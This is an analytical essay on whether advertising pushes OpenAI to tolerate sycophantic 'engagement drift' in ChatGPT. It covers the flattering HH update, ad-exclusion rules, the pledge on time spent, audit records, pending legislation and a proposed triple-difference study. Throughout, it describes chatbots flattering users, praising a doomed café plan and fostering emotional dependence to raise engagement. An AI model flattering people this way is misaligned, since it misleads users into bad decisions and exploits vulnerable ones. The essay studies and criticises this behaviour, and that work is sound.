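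The memo also called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should top rankings such as LM Arena, where people vote for whichever of two answers they prefer. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, took this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even at the cost of more sycophancy. The quoted parts of the memo don't support so strong a reading. Still, user signals had helped produce HH, so the plan relied on OpenAI's new tests to catch what its old ones had missed.

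Postponing ads to improve the chatbot could mean that advertising mattered little to OpenAI at that point, or equally that the company wanted a larger and more loyal audience before selling ads. The delay was short, as OpenAI announced its ad test less than seven weeks after the memo.

Palazzolo and Drew, in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*, put ChatGPT at 910 million weekly users, short of the billion that OpenAI's leaders had wanted by the end of 2025. The company missed that target and was still struggling to keep subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

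### Whether the incentive needed advertising

In 2025 OpenAI depended on subscribers, business customers and investors, and the investors valued it at $500 billion largely because they hoped it would grow. Those pressures were enough to make OpenAI count whether users came back each day as a measure of success, and use that measure in deciding which version of ChatGPT people received. A company can therefore have a reason to tolerate engagement drift without earning anything from ads.

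The prospect of ads may have added to that reason. Axios reported in 2024 that OpenAI was considering them, and by December 2025 the company had advertising work under way that it could postpone. Investors may have valued its free users partly as a future audience for ads. The Times account of the April decision doesn't mention advertising. Even if the staff who chose HH never thought about advertisers, they may have been pursuing a goal that existed partly because of future ads.

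OpenAI's failure to detect the drift is the weakest evidence of commercial influence. The company had no finished sycophancy test in April, but haste or a belief that flattery was a minor fault could explain that as well as commercial pressure could. OpenAI also sped up its work on such tests once the problem became public.

OpenAI's decision to overrule its Model Behavior team reveals more, because the company had both a warning and favorable user data and chose to follow the data. This supports the premise that companies let the value of usage affect which problems they correct. The team would probably have had an even harder time persuading the company if each return visit had also brought in ad revenue. But the team was overruled without that pressure, so the episode can't show how much difference advertising would have made.

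OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in response to subscribers who could cancel. A company funded only by ads might have resisted its users more easily, since losing a free user costs far less than losing a $20 subscription. But if it had given in, it would have had reason to restore the model for everyone.

A cleaner comparison would need a company that had ruled out advertising before it faced the same choices. Anthropic comes closest, and it was testing for sycophancy years before OpenAI had a test ready to use at launch. But it made its public pledge against ads only in February 2026, and it relies heavily on business customers, who have their own reasons to want accurate answers.

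## What could hold an ad-funded company back

Advertising also gives a company reasons to correct engagement drift. Advertisers avoid some conversations, OpenAI keeps ads out of others, and a chatbot's recommendations lose value if people stop trusting it. OpenAI also sells to businesses, which want accurate answers and may use the same models as free users. The fourth premise is that these pressures don't cancel the extra reward that advertising gives a company for use. They work best against crude flattery and drift that exploits users' distress, but do little about mild flattery in ordinary conversations.

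### Advertisers and unsuitable conversations

Few companies want their ads beneath a conversation about fraud or self-harm. *Explaining brand safety* (Rijo, 2026) defines brand safety as the practice of keeping ads away from content that no advertiser should fund. This practice has restrained an ad-funded service before, by keeping ad money away from shocking videos on YouTube.

OpenAI bars ads from conversations about subjects such as weapons, hacking and terrorism. It also lets some advertisers use "Negative Phrases" to avoid placements that conflict with their own policies. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), two companies that check whether ads appear in suitable places. Only a small group of chosen advertisers gets the IAS reports. Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Ads gains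 IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* that IAS didn't explain how it checks placements. OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers, so it is unclear how much of a conversation IAS can see.

Most drift would pass these checks, because they cover where an ad appears, not how the chatbot behaves. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether to put their savings into a café that sells soggy cereal. ChatGPT calls the idea brilliant, and an ad for accounting software appears below its answer. The conversation contains nothing on OpenAI's list of unsafe subjects, and the software company could gain a customer if the café opens. Brand-safety filters also often fail to detect low-quality material. According to Rijo, they rated "AI slop" as top-grade more than 70 percent of the time.

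Advertisers could object to the chatbot itself, even if their own ads appear in harmless places. If ChatGPT had carried ads in April 2025, some might have paused their spending when the flattering HH update was being mocked. But ChatGPT now has tens of thousands of advertisers, many of them small businesses that judge it by their sales. Few would notice if ChatGPT became slightly more flattering. They would probably press OpenAI to act only after a scandal, when it would have other reasons to do so.

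The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC expects advertisers to make companies more tolerant of engagement drift. It argues that advertisers become a second customer, "the one with the real money", and that the company starts to shape its users to suit them. OpenAI still earns most of its money elsewhere, so the quoted phrase doesn't yet describe its advertisers, but it would fit them better if OpenAI met its targets for 2030.

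### Conversations that earn no ad money

People like agreement most when they talk about their relationships and worries, and OpenAI shows no ads in many of those conversations. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on November 20, bar ads from conversations in which someone shows unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, discusses a sensitive health condition, or reveals vulnerability from causes such as grief, loneliness or relationship distress. Even a long conversation about loneliness should therefore bring in no ad revenue.

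This ban is the strongest of the restraints because it removes the direct reward for the most appealing kind of drift. But it applies only to individual conversations, so OpenAI can still profit when someone who confides in ChatGPT at night asks it about running shoes the next morning.

OpenAI has also often changed its ad rules. In January it said ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it stopped automatically blocking ads from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. By August it was accepting some health and finance advertisers, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes since March. By October OpenAI's help page had replaced "health" with "personal health", so ads may now appear near a question about how vaccines work but should not appear near one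 about the user's own diagnosis.

These changes opened up subjects that advertisers value, but none of them allowed ads beside conversations about loneliness or dependence. The wording on dependence has changed, though. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, a report from the advertising industry group NAI, says that OpenAI's policy in the spring excluded "emotionally reliant contexts". The November version excludes "unhealthy emotional dependence", and gives exclusive attachment and the displacement of human support as examples. OpenAI describes the November changes as clarifications, but read literally, the new wording covers less. Someone who asks ChatGPT for reassurance every day and still sees friends is emotionally reliant on it, but may not count as unhealthily dependent.

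To enforce the ban, OpenAI needs software that recognises emotional dependence, and the same software could help it detect drift. If the share of conversations it flags for dependence rose from 10 to 13 in 10,000 after an update, OpenAI would have a warning within days, which it lacked in March 2025. A company that screens conversations for dependence to protect its advertisers has much less excuse for not knowing that dependence is rising.

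A stricter filter would raise the count of blocked conversations even if users hadn't changed, and a looser one could hide a real increase. OpenAI also has a financial reason to prefer the looser filter, because it can't sell ads in blocked conversations.

### Trust that flattery can raise

People are more likely to act on a recommendation, or on the ad beneath it, if they believe advertisers can't buy the answers. According to Digiday's *‘Maybe ChatGPT is a different kind of a place’*, too many ads would erode the trust that leads people to reveal what they want, but advertisers will stop paying if ads never change what people do. Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust* reports that OpenAI's advertising leaders say they rank users' trust first, ahead of value to users, value to advertisers and revenue.

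That ranking gives OpenAI good reason to keep sponsors out of its answers and to limit the number of ads. It gives less reason to correct flattery, because flattery can raise trust, as Cheng and colleagues found. A company that put trust first and measured it by asking users could choose the more flattering version of its chatbot in good faith.

OpenAI's own reports don't help much here. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong", but it gave no figures then or in March. Even good figures would show only that the ads hadn't put people off, and wouldn't show whether people were right to trust the answers.

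Trust restrains drift only when people find out that the chatbot misled them. The owner of a failed café, for example, may blame the rent rather than the chatbot's advice. A company that wanted trust to act as a check could ask users a month later whether the advice had turned out well, and use their answers to compare versions of the chatbot.

### Business customers and shared models

Businesses provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, or at least $25 billion a year at the November pace. A 5 percent rise in use could add $150 million in ad revenue at the Cyber Monday pace, but losing 0.6 percent of business revenue would cancel that gain. A company should therefore be very careful about pleasing free users at the expense of business users, such as programmers and accountants, if it can't separate the two groups.

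The balance would change if advertising grew as OpenAI projects. In 2030, the same 5 percent could add up to $5 billion, more than a tenth of what OpenAI hopes to earn from developers that year. Mild flattery seems very unlikely to cost it that much business.

This restraint also depends on free users and businesses getting the same chatbot. HH reached both free and paying users, but OpenAI later restored GPT-4o for paying users only. It is unclear how far free and paid plans share models in late 2026. On its help page about ads, OpenAI says ads run on "separate systems from our chat model", but "chat model" could mean one model for everyone or whichever model each plan uses.

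Even a shared model can behave differently for different users. OpenAI can give each plan its own system prompt, and developers who pay for access write their own. It could also train a warmer version for personal conversations and a drier one for work. If it did, complaints from people who use the chatbot for work would no longer help protect lonely users. However, separate versions cost more to train and test, and it would be very embarrassing for the company if people found out that a version was more flattering only on the plans with ads.

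Shared models may also spread drift in the other direction, from free users to businesses. If OpenAI trained one model partly on the preferences of free users, who greatly outnumber everyone else, businesses would get some of the resulting flattery and could complain only about what they noticed.

### What OpenAI promised about time spent

When OpenAI announced ads in January 2026, it published five principles. In the last, it wrote "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and promised to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The first commitment rules out training a model to prolong conversations and, on an ordinary reading, choosing one version over another because people spend more minutes with it. It is consistent with a change OpenAI made in August 2025, when it began suggesting breaks to people in long sessions, which should reduce the time they spend.

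The pledge covers less than OpenAI's statement that month, which played down clicks as well as time spent. In 2025 OpenAI probably meant clicks within ChatGPT, since it had no ads then, but most of its ad campaigns now aim for clicks or the actions that follow them. The pledge also doesn't rule out judging success by how often people return, as OpenAI did in 2025.

By October 2026, OpenAI had removed "in ChatGPT" from the sentence on its help page, leaving "We don't optimize for time spent". The new wording is no weaker, because the promise could now extend to OpenAI's other products.

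But OpenAI tends to leave out this promise about time spent when it restates its principles. Its February announcement kept the heading "Long-term value", but the text beneath was about making ads relevant. The announcement ended with a list of what "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and control for users. OpenAI named the same three commitments in May, when it introduced pay-per-click ads. Short summaries leave things out, and the full principles stayed online throughout, but OpenAI has not included time spent among the commitments it calls permanent.

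Much depends on what "optimize" covers. A company could do most of the things that matter for drift and keep the pledge.

| Practice | Whether it would break the pledge |
|---|---|
| Training a model to make conversations longer | Yes |
| Choosing the version with the most minutes per user | Yes, on an ordinary reading |
| Choosing the version with the most messages per user | Not literally, though more messages usually take more time |
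| Choosing the version that brings most people back each day | No |
| Setting a target for daily active users | No |
| Leaving a change in place after time spent rises by accident | No |

Suppose version A brings the average person back four days a week for 12 minutes a day, and version B brings them back five days a week for 10 minutes a day. If the company chooses B, daily visits rise by a quarter, while weekly time rises only from 48 minutes to 50. The company could truthfully say time spent played no part in its decision. But if people came back more often because B was more flattering, the company would still have tolerated engagement drift.

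OpenAI's conduct in 2025 would have passed the same test, because HH's good results and the Code Orange target both concerned daily use, not time spent. OpenAI also presents growth in daily use as an achievement. Its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reported record numbers of daily and weekly users, which include anyone who returns, whether for help or for flattery.

DT Next's reprint of Zoë Hitzig's essay, *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made*, describes a still narrower rule, against pursuing engagement "solely to generate more advertising revenue". The published pledge has no such qualification. If staff apply the pledge that way, though, they could pursue engagement whenever the company had a second motive, which a company with subscribers always has.

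### Evidence that would show compliance

Outsiders can't tell from a chatbot's answers what its maker was aiming for. They would need records of how the company makes decisions. The most useful are its launch criteria, the written rules for which results lead the company to approve or block a new version. If a version can be approved because more users return each day, while a poor sycophancy score only prompts a discussion, the company is rewarding use, whatever it has promised. After HH, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with behaviour, so an auditor could ask which versions it has blocked since.

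The results of A/B tests would show how the company applies its rules. An auditor would need to see the rejected versions as well as the winners to know what the company gave up. The most informative tests are those in which one version had higher use and the other had higher quality. Suppose there were eight such tests in a year, and the company chose the version with higher use in seven. If it had no preference between use and quality, there would be only about a 3.5 percent chance of it choosing higher use in at least seven of the eight. The company might have other reasons for its choices, such as the winning versions being better at coding, but it would have to state them.

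Pay is simpler to check. A product manager whose bonus depends on daily active users has a reason to favour an agreeable version of the chatbot, even if nobody mentions advertising. An auditor could look for such targets, especially any that link ad revenue to the pay of people who shape the chatbot's behaviour.

Records of overruled warnings would help distinguish a company that didn't notice drift from one that noticed and went ahead. A dated note giving the objection, the reply and the name of the person who decided would have settled whether anyone named sycophancy before HH's launch. But auditors shouldn't just count warnings, because a company could improve its record by discouraging staff from writing them down.

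A company would find it hard to publish all of this in full, because test results reveal its plans to competitors. An outside auditor could read the records in confidence and publish only a judgement and some totals. The checks OpenAI announced in October don't do this. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) has a section on building confidence in its ad principles, but the work with DoubleVerify and IAS concerns whether ad placements are suitable.

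### Making such pledges binding

OpenAI can rewrite its principles at any time. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) argues that voluntary restraint by online platforms has failed repeatedly because advertising rewards engagement, and suggests treating AI as public infrastructure instead. This would remove the advertising incentive, but it would take much more work than enforcing a company's promise.

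American law already offers a partial remedy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it found that Facebook had made private information public while claiming to give people more control. A company that secretly trained its chatbot to prolong conversations after promising not to would risk similar action. Such a case would be difficult because the pledge is vague. The FTC would have to show that the company had "optimized" for time spent, and a company that chose between versions of its chatbot by whether users returned each day would have a good defence.

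State legislatures are considering more specific rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and records which ones address independent audits, engagement or advertising. A Michigan bill that has passed one chamber covers optimising for engagement but doesn't require an independent audit. Without an audit, a state would struggle to prove a violation, because the evidence is in the company's test results and internal messages.

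The most prominent federal proposal is the Youth AI Privacy Act, which Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced on March 25, 2026. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supports the bill, says it would bar companies from building manipulative, engagement-maximising features into chatbots, advertising to minors in them, or using minors' data to train them. According to LegisLetter's *S. 4199*, the FTC would have a year after the bill became law to write the rules.

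The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the bill on August 5, according to *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), from the senator's office. That appears to be the bill's latest step. The committee first weakened it and removed individuals' right to sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The House has already passed a rival package on children's online safety, which several senators have called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

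The bill would do little about the incentive that ads create in ChatGPT. OpenAI already shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, so a ban on advertising to them would mostly turn its current policy into law. The rule on engagement would matter more, because it would apply whether or not a company sells ads. But it covers the design of manipulative features, and drift is often unintended, so a company that left accidental flattery in place could argue that it had designed no such feature. Regulators could address this by requiring companies to test for drift and act on what they find.

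According to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker pushes AI safeguards for children and civil rights*, the bill applies when a company knows that a user is under 18. Daly (2026), in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, objects that protecting only some users pushes services to collect more data about everyone's age. Daly writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes many age-checking laws. The objection is a good one for drift because adults also find it hard to notice flattery. A rule that covered all users would protect them without requiring anyone to prove their age.

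### A test using the arrival of ads

OpenAI introduced ads country by country, and only on the Free and Go plans, so researchers could compare people who had ads with people who didn't. For example, they could test whether ads led OpenAI to make ChatGPT end more of its answers with unnecessary questions. They could send the same prompts in January and May 2026 from free and Plus accounts in the United States, where ads began in February, and in the United Kingdom, where they began in the summer.

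Researchers subtract the change among Plus users in the United States from the change among free users there, which removes the effect of any update that reached both plans. They then do the same for the United Kingdom and subtract that result from the American one, which removes the effect of changes OpenAI made to the free plan everywhere. Economists call this a triple difference. The table gives invented figures for the share of answers that end with an unnecessary question.

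| Accounts | January | May, if OpenAI changed the prompt only where ads appear | May, if OpenAI changed a model everyone shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Free | 30% | 38% | 38% |
| US, Plus | 30% | 35% | 38% |
| UK, Free | 30% | 35% | 38% |
| UK, Plus | 30% | 35% | 38% |
| Estimated effect of ads | – | 3 points | 0 |

In the first case, an unrelated update added 5 points for everyone, and the new prompt added 3 more for Americans on the free plan. The test detects those 3 points. In the second case, OpenAI let a change through in the shared model because ads had made extra use more valuable. Everyone received it, including people who never see an ad, so the test detects no difference. A result of zero would therefore be good evidence against special treatment of users who see ads, but almost no evidence about whether ads influenced the decision that matters most, which is what to allow in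 the shared model.

The test would also need about 120,000 answers, or 15,000 from each of the four groups in each month, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. This assumes that each answer is independent of the others. Collecting that many is feasible, since the audit of ChatGPT's ads with simulated accounts included more than 127,000 conversations.

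Other comparisons within ChatGPT are harder to interpret. Temporary Chats carry no ads, but they also don't use memory, which can itself affect sycophancy. Free users can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages and no image tools, but those who do probably differ from those who don't. Minors' accounts have no ads, but OpenAI may treat them differently for safety reasons. People in the European Economic Area didn't initially get personalised ads, so comparing them with users elsewhere could help show whether personalisation matters, provided that OpenAI hadn't also changed the chatbot to comply with European law.

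Timing creates two more problems. First, the Go plan arrived in the United States less than four weeks before the first ads, so it would be hard to separate their effects there. Go had been on sale much longer in some other countries, beginning with a trial in India in August 2025 (Willison, 2026), and ads reached those countries later. Second, if OpenAI was already tolerating drift in 2025 because it expected to sell ads, the January answers would include the effect researchers were looking for.

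Nobody can question the January version of ChatGPT anymore, but researchers could ask volunteers for their old conversations, along with the country, plan and date of each. The comparison would be rougher because people asked different things in May than in January. OpenAI has better records, including which model and system prompt produced each answer and which accounts could receive ads. Researchers could also start collecting answers in some of the countries that ads haven't reached, before they arrive. OpenAI's ads covered 63 countries in September, while it had been selling Go in 171 by January.

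It is unclear whether anyone has published a study of how ads affect a chatbot's answers. The analysis that Friedler and colleagues discuss examined who sees ads, not whether ads changed the answers. OpenAI is working with three measurement companies on geographic experiments to find out how many sales its ads cause. It could use the same general method to test whether ads affect sycophancy, follow-up questions and how people feel about the advice a month later.

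To study a change in a shared model, researchers could instead follow ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini over several years and see whether sycophancy rises more at companies that come to depend on ads. But there are few such companies, and they differ in their training methods and customers, so researchers could easily mistake some other difference for the effect of advertising. Launch records would be more informative, because they could show whether OpenAI became more willing to accept a flattering version as its ad revenue grew.
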